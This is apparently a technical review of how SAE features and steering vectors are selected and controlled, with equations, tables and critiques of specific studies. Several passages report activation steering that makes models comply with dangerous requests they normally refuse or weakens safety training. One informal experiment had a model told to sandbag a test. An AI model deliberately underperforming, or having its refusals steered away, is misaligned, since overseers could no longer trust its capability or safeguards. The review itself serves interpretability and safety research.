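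All rankings of this type face a more basic objection. Suppose two entries of an activation always rise and fall together in ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first entry fits perfectly, yet steering the first entry alone doesn't change the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more broadly that observations of natural activations don't in general determine the size or even the sign of a steering effect.

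They measured the gap on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. For each task they fitted a regression of the correct answer's log-probability on how far the activation pointed along each feature, and took the ten features with the largest coefficients. Then they steered by small amounts in both directions along each of these features. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of steering, depending on the model, and it had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the feature–task pairs.

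Sampling noise can't explain the difference in size, but it could explain that many wrong signs. The better evidence on sign comes from the 80 pairs where both the coefficient and the effect estimated from the model's gradient were clearly different from zero. In 22 of those pairs, the coefficient and the estimated effect had opposite signs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a truth probe. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour on 6.8% of statements, while removing 16 that were both aligned and gradient-sensitive changed it on 12.1%.

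The output score avoids this objection because it comes from an actual intervention. Guo and colleagues instead favour the gradient of the answer's log-probability along the feature's direction. For small steps, it predicted the sign of the effect for all 380 pairs and the size almost exactly. For steps of five times a feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own size for 39% to 60% of pairs, depending on the model. A gradient can also be large because the feature interferes with the answer. When Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing sets of features to remove, they scored each set by the absolute change in the answer's log-probability, so a set that ruined a correct answer could score as high as one that strengthened it.

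## Does choosing features by how much they change the output favour disruptive ones?

The output score measures only how much a feature raises the probability of its own words. Δ Token Confidence, a newer way of choosing SAE features, ranks them by how much they change the shape of the next-token distribution, regardless of which tokens become more likely, so by itself it can't distinguish targeted features from disruptive ones. Features chosen this way still got higher AxBench scores than features chosen by output score. Disruption alone can't easily explain the higher scores, but the way the researchers picked the winning sets of features might explain much of the difference.

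### How the measure works

Xu Wang, Yan Hu and colleagues introduced the measure in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. It builds on token confidence,

C = −(1/k) Σ ln p₍ᵢ₎

where p₍₁₎ to p₍ₖ₎ are the k highest next-token probabilities. They run the model on "From my experience," twice, once normally and once with a single SAE feature amplified by a factor of ten, and take the difference:

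ΔC = C(steered) − C(unsteered)

The features with the largest absolute ΔC become candidates for steering.

Their main experiments use k = 1, so C is the negative logarithm of the highest probability. A ΔC of −0.69 means that this probability doubled, and +0.69 means that it halved, though a different token may be the most likely one after steering. Their histograms of ΔC run from about −2 to +3. At +3, the highest probability is a twentieth of what it was, so no token has more than 5%.

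According to the paper's main text, all other features stay unchanged during the amplification, but according to the appendix, they are set to zero. If the rebuilt activation replaces the original, zeroing the other features also deletes most of what the model had computed about the prompt, so ΔC would partly measure that deletion.

### Which tokens moved

Token confidence sorts the probabilities by size, so it does not depend on which token has which probability. If one token has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, and steering swaps them, token confidence C stays the same for every k, but the KL divergence is 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats.

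Even very precise steering can rank low by this measure. A feature that swapped the probabilities of "run" and "runs" and changed nothing else would be close to ideal for changing the verb form, but its ΔC would be zero, so it would come last.

The measure can also score the wrong change highly. Features A and B from the earlier KL example had almost the same KL, but only A raised the concept token. With k = 4, C rises by 0.16 for A and 0.14 for B. With k = 1, C falls by 0.29 for A and 0.19 for B. A ranks first either way, but only because its final probabilities are more uneven. If A had given its 60% to an unrelated token and left the concept token with 8%, its score would have been the same.

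### Sure, unsure or broken

For k above 1, C can be high when the model is either very sure or very unsure. Its lowest possible value is ln k, which it reaches when k tokens share all the probability equally. C rises if one of them takes nearly all the probability, because the log probabilities of the other k − 1 tokens become very negative. It also rises if the probability spreads over the rest of the vocabulary.

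| Next-token probabilities | C with k = 1 | C with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.46 |
| Even split over 4 tokens | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Even split over 100,000 tokens | 11.5 | 11.5 |

With k = 4, flattening a peaked distribution first lowers C and then raises it past its starting value. An even split over 32 tokens has a C of 3.47, almost the same as the peaked distribution in the first row. A feature that moved the model from 97% probability on one token to an even split over 32 would therefore have a ΔC of 0.004, although the KL would be about 3.3 nats (if the original four tokens are among the 32).

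Wang, Hu and colleagues say that a lower C implies higher confidence and a higher C implies a flatter top k. This is right for k = 1 but wrong for k = 4, as the first two rows of the table show. They take the formula from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where a high C instead means a peaked distribution and a surer model. Fu and colleagues use C to judge a model's attempts at maths problems, dropping the low-confidence attempts and taking a weighted vote among the rest.

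Fu and colleagues' reading of C works because they use k = 20 on models that are usually sure of the next token. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains that when one candidate holds nearly all the probability, the others have tiny shares, which push C up. In Fu and colleagues' histograms for one maths competition, the average C of an attempt mostly lies between 14 and 22. An even split over 100,000 tokens would give 11.5, so even a total collapse to an even split would lower C from these values. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses k = 5, limits the interpretation to the range that Fu and colleagues had in mind.

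The misreading does little harm to the steering results, because the main runs use k = 1 and Wang, Hu and colleagues try features from both ends of the ranking. But this means they treat sharpening and flattening as equally promising. Features at the negative end concentrate probability on one token, as the "hair" feature probably would, while features at the positive end leave no token clearly most likely, as generic disruption often does.

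### Ninety SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, covering five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they drew 100 features at random from 1,000 that a language model had labelled. They steered with each feature at six strengths, using five instructions to choose the best strength and five others to compute the AxBench score.

| Average AxBench score (out of 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
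|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by ΔC | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| Gain of ΔC over output score | 41% | 37% | 13% |

The last row averages about 30%, but the paper's headline figure is a 52.52% improvement over the output score. Compared with no selection, ΔC raised scores by an average of 127.63% and the output score raised them by 75.11%. The paper subtracts the second percentage from the first, which gives a gap of 52.52 percentage points relative to the unselected score. An "improvement over" the output score would normally be measured relative to the output score, which makes the gain 30%.

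The paper also describes the advantage as consistent across architectures. ΔC won in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and architecture. One of its three losses was nearly a tie (0.301 against 0.310). Another was much larger, with ΔC reaching 0.143 and the output score 0.389 for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

### Keeping the best set

The answer depends largely on how features are picked from the ranking. Wang, Hu and colleagues formed sets from the outermost one to five features at each end of the ranking, and from the outermost 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If they ranked the 100 features that had steering scores, that makes up to 14 different sets per SAE, of one to 20 features each. They scored the sets with AxBench and kept the best one for each SAE.

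Keeping the best of several sets raises the average score even if the ranking is worthless. Suppose a tenth of an SAE's features score 1.3 and the rest score zero. A feature picked at random then scores 0.13 on average, about the same as the unselected score on Gemma-2-2B. If we pick three at random and keep the best, the average rises to 1.3 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 0.35, which is higher than the 0.328 obtained with ΔC on this model.

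Real scores are less extreme than this, and the actual sets overlap and mostly contain several features, so the true effect is probably smaller. The effect also doesn't guarantee a good result, since the Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B improved only from 0.122 to 0.143. But it is large enough in principle to account for the whole advantage over the output score. Selection by output score used sets of the same size, but apparently from only one end of the ranking, so there were fewer chances of a good result by luck.

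The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to shuffle the features, form sets from the shuffled list in the same way and keep the best one. This control is worth running because Liu and colleagues found, across several steering methods and tasks, that simply taking the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best choice.

The paper's closest equivalent to a control is a comparison with the 10% of features that had the most accurate labels. These scored 35% below the unselected average on Gemma-2-2B, 10% above it on Qwen-2.5-3B and 19% below it on Gemma-2-9B. This shows that using fewer features doesn't raise the score by itself. But the comparison used one fixed set per SAE, so it doesn't measure the benefit of keeping the best of many.

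In a significance test across all 90 SAEs, ΔC beat the output score by an average of 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.131. The interval accounts for differences between SAEs. But if picking the best set inflated the ΔC scores, every resample contains the same inflation, so the test can't rule this out.

The results for other values of k suggest that the details of the measure matter less than one might expect. On Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.264 with k = 3, 0.314 with k = 5 and 0.245 with k = 10. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the scores for the same values of k were 0.370, 0.302 and 0.343. The main setting, k = 1, had the highest average score on both models.

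C means different things at k = 1 and k = 10, yet every version beat both the unselected features and the output score. Performance shows no clear trend with k, since k = 5 is second best on Gemma and worst on Qwen. The versions may all do well because they remove the same inert features, or because the best of several sets tends to look good under any ranking.

### Did the selected features damage the text?

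The AxBench score is the best evidence against pure disruption, because features that only produced gibberish would have scored zero and lowered the average. But a feature that makes the text incoherent at high strength can be useful at low strength, and AxBench chooses the strength separately for each feature. A large ΔC may simply mean that the model is sensitive enough to the feature for one of the six strengths to work.

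A response with milder damage can still score well. One that gets 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency (the rating for text with noticeable errors) scores 1.2 overall, three times the best average in the experiment. The paper doesn't report separate fluency ratings, which would show whether this happened often.

The paper instead reports the instruction ratings, in an appendix on whether ΔC picks features that make the text incoherent. These ratings stayed between about 1.5 and 2 with every selection method, which the paper presents as reassuring. But the judge is told to rate only whether the text is on the right topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness", so a broken sentence about the right subject can get full marks. Only the fluency rating could provide that reassurance, but it is part of the overall score, which doesn't show how much fluency changed.

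Wang, Hu and colleagues also argue that ΔC finds features for which small interventions have a strong, directional effect. But they measure ΔC at a single large amplification, so the measurement doesn't show what a small intervention would do.

Two features that they present as good for steering illustrate the problem. One, from Gemma-2-2B, has a steering score of 1.32 and is labelled "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". When they steered with it after "I heard that", the model wrote about The Body Shop planning to open a new branch. The sentence is readable and contains words for actions, as most sentences do. A judge could find this concept in unsteered text too, so a high score is weak evidence of what the feature did.

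The other feature, from Qwen-2.5-3B, scores 1.02 and has the label "numerical values related to comparisons". Its text has plenty of numbers and comparisons, but it is also damaged. It equates 2,000 feet with 2,500 metres and then with a mile, and ends with "three times it's actual". Wang, Hu and colleagues offer these as examples of features that steer well but are hard to explain, and two examples can't show how common the pattern is.

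The paper's broader conclusion also depends on selecting features by ΔC. Before selection, SAEs with more accurate feature labels tended to steer somewhat better. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs. After selection, the correlation fell to 0.08, which isn't significantly different from zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer best.

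The correlation would fall in this way if ΔC favoured disruptive features with vague labels, but it could also fall simply because the two scores now cover different sets of features. The interpretability score is still averaged over all 100 features of an SAE, while the steering score is averaged over only the few that were selected. An average over a few features is noisier, and it may have little to do with the labels of the features that were not selected.

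### Searching for large effects directly

There is better evidence that large effects can be meaningful from a method that looks for nothing else. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, trained steering vectors without naming any behaviour in advance. For a single prompt, their objective amounts to

maximise Σ ‖aₜ(v) − aₜ(0)‖ᵖ, with ‖v‖ = R

where v is a vector added at an early layer, aₜ(v) is the resulting activation at a later layer and token position t, and the sum runs over positions. A larger exponent p gives more weight to the positions that change most. R fixes the length of the vector.

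For very small R and p = 2, every search would lead to the same most sensitive direction (or its opposite), for the same reason as with KL. At larger R, the objective has many local maxima, and different random starts can lead to different vectors. Mack and Turner also found that requiring the vectors to be at right angles to one another was useful, especially in larger models.

In most of the examples they tried, the trained vectors produced fluent, varied text over a range of R between values too small to have an effect and values large enough to produce gibberish. Their impression was that random vectors had no such range. A random vector of the same length as an interesting trained one usually made the model rephrase its normal answer, if it changed anything. They argue that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later layers use.

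Some of the vectors have effects that generic disruption should not produce. One, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, raised Qwen-1.8B's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%, an improvement that damage is very unlikely to cause. Another made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model comply with a dangerous request that it normally refuses, and subtracting one such vector made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to tie one's shoes. A vector that merely flattened the model's answers wouldn't have opposite effects when added and subtracted, although a general push towards compliance would.

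However, most of the 32 vectors that Mack and Turner trained on the dangerous request only rephrased the refusal, much as random vectors do. They discuss four that they found interesting, and they left systematic measures of fluency for later work. *unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports a similar yield. It trained 20 LoRAs (small add-ons to the weights) with a modified KL loss to push a Qwen model towards new behaviours, and five of them corresponded to steering vectors with a clear interpretation.

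So a search for large effects can find meaningful directions far more often than random sampling does, but someone still has to check the results. The comparison with ΔC is also inexact. Mack and Turner hold the vector's length fixed, so a large effect shows that the model is sensitive to that direction. ΔC multiplies each feature's own activation by ten, so a feature with a larger activation gets a longer vector and can rank higher for that reason alone.

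### A floor, a ceiling and a missing test

A feature that doesn't change the output can't steer it, so discarding features with tiny effects should help whether or not larger effects are better. This may explain most of ΔC's gain over no selection. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) discards features with tiny effects but doesn't favour larger effects among the rest. It first ranks features by how much more often they are active on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then drops any feature that changes the next-token probabilities by less than 0.01 in total.

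Output change can also be used to set an upper limit on steering strength. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes attempts to replace one concept with another, such as Hawaii with Oklahoma. All seven successes had a KL below 12, so a higher KL was a good reason to reduce the steering. But 12 apparent failures also fell below that threshold. Three of those were due to flaws in the scoring, such as missed correct answers, and three came from features that weren't specific enough to the target. The exact threshold means little with so few successes, but it makes sense that too much change would rule out success even though a moderate amount doesn't ensure it.

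Neither study shows whether, between the floor and the ceiling, features with a larger ΔC steer better or just disrupt more. A test could use all 9,000 features that Wang, Hu and colleagues steered, rather than selected sets. For each feature, a judge would rate the steered text for fluency, for the feature's own concept and for the concept of another feature chosen at random. If features with a larger ΔC steer better, the rating for their own concept should rise with ΔC and the rating for the random concept shouldn't. If they just disrupt more, fluency should fall as ΔC rises, and any rise in the concept ratings should be about the same for both. The rating for the random concept would also expose labels so vague that they fit almost any text.

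Judging one SAE's outputs cost about $5, so rating all 90 again would cost around $450. Nobody seems to have published the result.

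## What does comparison with a random direction show?

The most direct check for generic disruption is to steer with an unrelated direction, usually a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. If the steering vector changes the behaviour much more than the random one, length alone can't explain the effect. But this doesn't rule out disruption, because a random vector often disturbs the model less than a learned vector of the same length.

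### Drawing the vector

For activations with d entries, researchers draw d independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, collect them in a vector z and rescale it to the length of the steering vector v:

r = ‖v‖ · z / ‖z‖

The normal distribution makes every direction equally likely. Uniform random numbers between −1 and 1 would make directions towards the corners of a cube more likely. The researchers then add r at the same layer, token positions and strengths as v.

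The lengths have to match because vectors built from different data can differ a lot in length. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) compared vectors that make a model refuse more or fewer requests. In one model, the longest vector was about twice as long as the shortest before rescaling. They point out that without rescaling, the longer vectors would have looked more efficient because of their length rather than their direction.

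Luo and colleagues include this control in their audit and note that it preserves only scale. If v outperforms this control, that shows the direction of v matters, but not that it matters because of the concept.

### Nearly perpendicular to everything

A random vector is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. To see why, turn the coordinate axes so that v lies along the first one. The cosine of the angle between r and v is then the first coordinate of r divided by the length of r. After this division, the squares of the d coordinates sum to one. No coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical (root-mean-square) cosine is

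1/√d

Activations in Llama 2 13B have d = 5,120 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.014 in size, which puts the two within one degree of a right angle. Fewer than one in a trillion random directions would have a cosine of 0.1 or more, positive or negative.

Random vectors test v only against directions unrelated to it. Suppose a "flattery" vector just makes the model cheerful. Steering with a cheerfulness vector could reveal this, but no realistic number of random draws will produce a vector close to the cheerfulness vector.

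The test is also easy to pass. Adding a small vector changes a concept score in proportion to the vector's cosine with the score's gradient. A steering vector with a cosine of 0.1 is 84 degrees from the gradient, so almost all of it is irrelevant to the score, but it would still have about seven times the effect of a typical random vector.

### How many draws

If v were no different from a random direction, it would be equally likely to take any rank in a list of itself and B random vectors. This gives the p-value

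p = (1 + number of random vectors that do at least as well as v) / (B + 1)

With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), however large the effect of v. That minimum is 0.5 with one draw, about 0.048 with 20, and 0.01 with 99.

Studies that run many tests need far more random directions, because the number of random draws limits how small a p-value can be. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, though with resampled data rather than random vectors. One of their secondary analyses had 1,300 tests with 10,000 resamples each, so no p-value could be below about 0.0001. After correction for multiple testing, the smallest p-value had to be below about 0.00004 for any result to be significant. They acknowledge that no effect could have reached significance, whatever its size.

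Many steering studies use only a few random vectors and calculate uncertainty over prompts rather than over random vectors. With enough prompts, they can measure precisely how much v's effect differs from that of one particular random vector, but this doesn't show how much the result would change with a different one.

The variation between random draws can be small. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors with the same length as a CAA vector. With the original answer format, the CAA vector's standardised effect relative to the random control averaged 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the draws. Five draws can't give a rank-based p-value below 0.17, but with so little variation, a sixth is unlikely to match the CAA vector unless a small minority of random directions have very different effects from the rest.

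### Random vectors have effects of their own

A steering experiment by Jung and colleagues shows that a random vector isn't a neutral baseline. They had OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, write long stories, and trained a linear probe to predict from its activations whether the next event would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then steered the model along the probe's direction as it wrote new stories, with 100 stories per condition at each strength. They measured the average share of a story's events that a language model labelled as social.

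The control was a single random vector with the same length as the learned direction and exactly perpendicular to it. Making a random vector perpendicular changes it very little when there are thousands of dimensions.

| Change in the share of social events, in percentage points | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector, compared with no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
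| Learned direction added, compared with no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Learned direction subtracted, compared with no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Learned direction added, compared with random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Learned direction subtracted, compared with random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The learned direction's effect differed from the random vector's by 18 to 34 points, always in the intended way, so the vector's length alone doesn't explain it. But the random vector caused a fall about a quarter as large as subtracting the learned direction did. A study that only tried to make stories less social, and compared them only with unsteered stories, would have overstated the learned direction's effect.

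Averaging the effects of adding and subtracting the learned direction gives another estimate of the generic part, because whatever reverses with the sign cancels out. The averages are −3.6 and −3.3 points at the two strengths. Both lie within the 95% intervals for the random vector's effect, so the same generic disruption could explain the averages and the random vector's effect. Subtracting the random vector as well as adding it would have helped to check this, since opposite effects would suggest that the vector happened to point slightly away from social events. Jung and colleagues call a single random direction a limited control.

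Steering in a random direction can also weaken safety training. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that it raised models' compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

### When the learned vector does more damage

Jung and colleagues had first tried both OLMo and Gemma-4-31B in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. In Gemma, at eight times their basic strength, adding the learned direction made the stories 12 points less social, and the model that annotated the stories flagged 22 of the 30 as degenerate. Subtracting the direction made them 14 points less social, and the annotator flagged 29 of the 30. At the two higher strengths, it flagged every story steered with the learned direction. It flagged none of the stories steered with the random vector.

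Gemma's learned direction would have easily beaten the random vector on effect size, even though it mostly degraded the text. Some studies try to avoid this problem by matching their control directions on KL divergence instead of vector length.

Bodin and colleagues found something similar with CAA. They steered two models towards and away from refusal, using vectors from seven safety datasets, two CAA vectors and one random vector per model, all of equal length. A prompt counted as a success if any tested strength produced the intended kind of answer without garbling it. They also recorded how often the text broke down before any strength worked.

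| Vector | Tülu-3-8B: success | Tülu-3-8B: broke down first | Llama-3.1-8B: success | Llama-3.1-8B: broke down first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safety datasets | 0.730–0.990 | 0.010–0.216 | 0.667–0.960 | 0.028–0.181 |
| CAA, from the answer letter | 0.168 | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.473 |
| CAA, averaged over the answer | 0.459 | 0.373 | 0.089 | 0.594 |
| Random | 0.182 | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.116 |

All seven dataset vectors beat the random one by a wide margin. The CAA vector from the answer letter did no better than random in either model, and it broke the text about four times as often. Without the random vector for comparison, a success rate of 0.168 might have looked like weak steering. The test covered only one set of refusal questions in two related models, so it doesn't show that CAA fails in general.

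The random vector succeeded partly because the scoring required only one success, at any strength. A random control is only fair if it gets the same search over strengths as the steering vector, as it did here.

### Random planes

Instead of adding a vector, *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates the part of each activation that lies in a chosen plane in activation space. A full rotation takes a model from refusal to compliance and back. As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane spanned by two random directions. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, refusal changed erratically with the angle, and the text was often incoherent or irrelevant.

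This control is probably weaker than it looks. A rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of the part that lies in the plane. By the same argument as for the cosine, a random plane typically contains only √(2/d) of an activation's length. That is 2.2% for d = 4,096, so the rotation moves the activation by at most about 4.4% of its length. Vu and Nguyen built the refusal plane from directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it probably contains a much larger part of each activation. If so, the random rotations moved activations less, and the size of the movement could still explain why only the refusal rotation had an effect.

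Another test used planes with one random axis and one axis along the refusal direction. Steering then worked noticeably less well in most models, but Qwen2.5-7B was still easy to control. The refusal direction seems to account for most of the steering effect in that model.

### Other meaningful directions

The success of early methods such as Activation Addition and ITI, both from 2023, did not show whether steering needs one particular direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with nonrandom control vectors of equal length.

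The prompts contained ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, but the answers were shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The steering vector was meant to restore the right answer. It was built by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads over prompts with correct examples.

They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this by the rise from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the steered layer and every later one, so a score of 1 means that steering worked as well as the copying. They tested the present-to-past task in Qwen2.5-7B and the English-to-Spanish task in Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 new prompts for each.

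| Direction, all at equal length | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Difference between correct and shuffled activations, same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| The same difference, averaged over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, all three structured alternatives did at least as well as the task's own vector (95% interval 0.384 to 0.720), while the random vector did much worse (0.090 to 0.270). Someone using only a random control would have concluded that both models' steering vectors were specific to their tasks.

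The difference between correct and shuffled activations should itself carry information about the task, so its success in Qwen doesn't mean that the steering vector was merely disruptive. The vector for a different task is a better test, and it raised the correct past-tense answers at least as much as the past-tense vector did. Both vectors may carry something the tasks share, but then the effect isn't specific to the past tense.

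The vectors were also far longer than the typical difference between correct and shuffled activations: 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. At full length, even the random vectors clearly pushed Qwen towards the right answer and Llama away from it.

Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, and chose both because steering worked well there, so the contrast may have little to do with general differences between Qwen and Llama. Even Llama's specific vector may not represent the task in the abstract, since a separate test with reassigned answer labels gave evidence against that interpretation.

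An unrelated SAE feature can also serve as a control. In an informal experiment, researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on a multiple-choice test, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They tried to restore its performance with SAE features, including one labelled as intentional misrepresentation of true capability. Some features partly restored it, but so did one for Japanese emoticons, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Disruption is a plausible explanation, because earlier work had recovered hidden abilities by adding noise to a model's weights or activations. The researchers don't seem to have tried a random vector at the same layer, which would have been a useful comparison.

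Researchers can also build structured controls from the data behind the steering vector. Luo and colleagues draw random directions from the space spanned by the eight principal components along which activations vary most. They also take the activation difference for each contrasting pair, flip the sign of each difference at random, and average the results. This second control uses the same data and method as the steering vector, but it removes the consistent link between the sign and the concept.

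Sign-flipped vectors can still point largely along v, or directly against it. Each pair's difference combines a part shared by all pairs, roughly v, with a part specific to that pair. Averaging the differences with random signs shrinks both parts by about the same factor, so rescaling the result to full length restores much of the shared part. If the shared part makes up a quarter of each difference's squared length, the typical cosine with v is about 0.4 regardless of the number of pairs, compared with 0.014 for a random vector. This control therefore partly steers towards or away from the concept, so a steering vector that does not outperform it may still be targeted.

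## What changes when the control directions disrupt the model equally?

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector may disturb the model much less, and so perform worse in the comparison for a reason unrelated to the concept. To remove this difference, researchers use KL-matched controls, scaling each control direction until its average KL on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour (its off-target KL) equals the steering vector's. In two studies using these controls, CAA vectors mostly still outperformed random directions, so their direction matters. This doesn't show that the direction represents the intended concept, or that no other direction would work as well.

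### Equal length, unequal disruption

For small steps, the KL that a vector causes depends on the matrix G, which describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. A random unit vector spreads its squared length evenly over G's eigenvectors on average, so its expected vᵀGv is the average eigenvalue. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries and one eigenvector has a quarter of the eigenvalues' total. A vector along that eigenvector would cause 1,024 times the KL of a typical random vector of the same length. The random vector would have to be 32 times as long to cause the same KL. Wang and colleagues found that real models can be very uneven in this way.

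Larger perturbations also have unequal effects. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations towards various directions while keeping their length fixed. The most responsive direction had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive one, measured by KL divergence. In an example from Gemma-2-9B, wealth and gender directions built from contrasting prompts typically changed later activations more than random directions did at the same angle.

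They also found that the model was less sensitive to a mixture of two such directions than to either one alone, after allowing for its sensitivity to each. Mixtures of two random directions showed no such drop. One explanation they consider is that models suppress small mixtures of many features as noise. A random direction is such a mixture, so it may disrupt the model less than most other controls of the same length.

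### Matching the damage

To match directions, Luo and colleagues first set aside a collection of neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour and choose a target KL. For each direction, they then search for the strength c at which the average KL over 16 tokens hits the target. If a direction causes 0.025 nats at strength 2, for example, strength 4 should cause about 0.1, because KL grows with the square of the strength. They measure the behaviour only after fixing every strength, so the search can't favour the steering vector by picking the strength at which it happens to work best.

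A short derivation shows what this comparison isolates. Call the matched KL κ, the behaviour score s and its gradient with respect to the activation ∇s. F is the same kind of sensitivity matrix as G, here for the neutral prompts. For small steps,

κ ≈ ½c²·vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c·vᵀ∇s

Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

The numerator is how fast the behaviour score rises along v, and the denominator is how much v disturbs neutral text. Doubling the length of v doubles both, so the ratio doesn't depend on v's length. Since κ is the same for every direction, directions can differ only in this ratio, which is the change in behaviour per unit of disruption.

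Comparing vectors at equal KL instead of equal strength can reverse their ranking. Suppose vectors A and B have the same length, with vᵀ∇s = 2 and vᵀFv = 4 for A, and vᵀ∇s = 1 and vᵀFv = 0.25 for B. At equal strength, A changes the behaviour score twice as much as B. When both are scaled to a KL of 0.1 nats, A changes the score by 0.45 and B changes it by 0.89.

The match holds only for the prompts used to measure the KL. If those prompts are neutral, a direction that barely affects ordinary prose but badly disrupts yes/no questions would receive a high strength and then disrupt a yes/no test. The formula is also only approximate at useful strengths. In Luo and colleagues' checks, KL followed the squared rule, but the change in behaviour didn't stay proportional to √κ.

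### An audit with 960 control directions

Luo and colleagues built a CAA vector against sycophancy and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. They tested it on 128 questions, measuring the gap between the logits of the truthful and sycophantic answers. The controls were 320 random directions, 320 random combinations of the eight main principal components of the activations, and 320 sign-randomised directions, made by randomly flipping the signs of the activation differences behind the CAA vector and then averaging them. Every direction had to cause between 0.09 and 0.11 nats of KL on the neutral prompts.

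An earlier run with 100 directions per family was too small to give a positive result, because its smallest possible p-value, after correction for testing three families, was 3/101 (about 0.03), which is above the threshold of 0.01.

The CAA vector raised the score by 4.23 logits on average.

| | Random | Principal components | Sign-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the effect, in logits | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
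| Directions that did better than CAA | 0 of 320 | 0 of 320 | 4 of 320 |
| Corrected p-value | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of the cosine with CAA | 0.014 | 0.338 | 0.577 |
| Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 0% | 7.8% | 25.3% |

CAA beat every principal-component direction and comfortably beat every random direction, the best of which reached only 2.78. It missed the threshold against the sign-randomised family because four of those directions did better. With the same correction, it would have passed if only two had done better, so this result depends on a couple of draws.

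Luo and colleagues also required the vector to hold up on the questions where it worked worst. They measured this with the seventh-smallest of the 128 changes, roughly the fifth percentile. For CAA it was −1.5, so the vector made the model more sycophantic by at least 1.5 logits on seven questions. CAA failed this test against all three families. The p-value against random directions was 0.97, so nearly all of them did at least as well. A vector with a strong but variable effect can easily fail such a test, and Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often a good vector would pass. They treat the failure as a lack of evidence for a specific effect, not as evidence that there is none.

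### The part of the effect that ignores the sign

Random directions raised the score by 1.12 logits on average, or 26.5% of CAA's effect. The small-step formula predicts an average near zero, because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so any effect that reverses with the sign should cancel out over 320 draws. The increase must come from something that pushes the score the same way regardless of the vector's sign, as generic disruption tends to do.

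Flattening would fit the result if the unsteered model leaned towards the sycophantic answers. A general drop in the model's tendency to say "yes" would also fit, because in the pairs that Luo and colleagues used to build the vector, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes".

Almost all of CAA's effect reverses with the sign of the vector. Adding the vector raised the score by 4.23 and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90, so the two changes average only +0.17. The 26.5% figure therefore does not mean that 26.5% of CAA's own effect is generic. Random directions may behave differently because they need much longer vectors to reach the same KL, which takes them further outside the range where effects are proportional to strength.

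The same calculation changes the interpretation of another result. Luo and colleagues grouped the control directions by their cosine with the CAA vector and averaged the effects in each group. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 already reached 73% of CAA's effect, and those at 0.69 reached 91%. They point out that the curve is fairly flat at high cosines, but would need to be steep there to support a claim to have found the one right direction. Pairing the groups with positive and negative cosines leads to a different interpretation.

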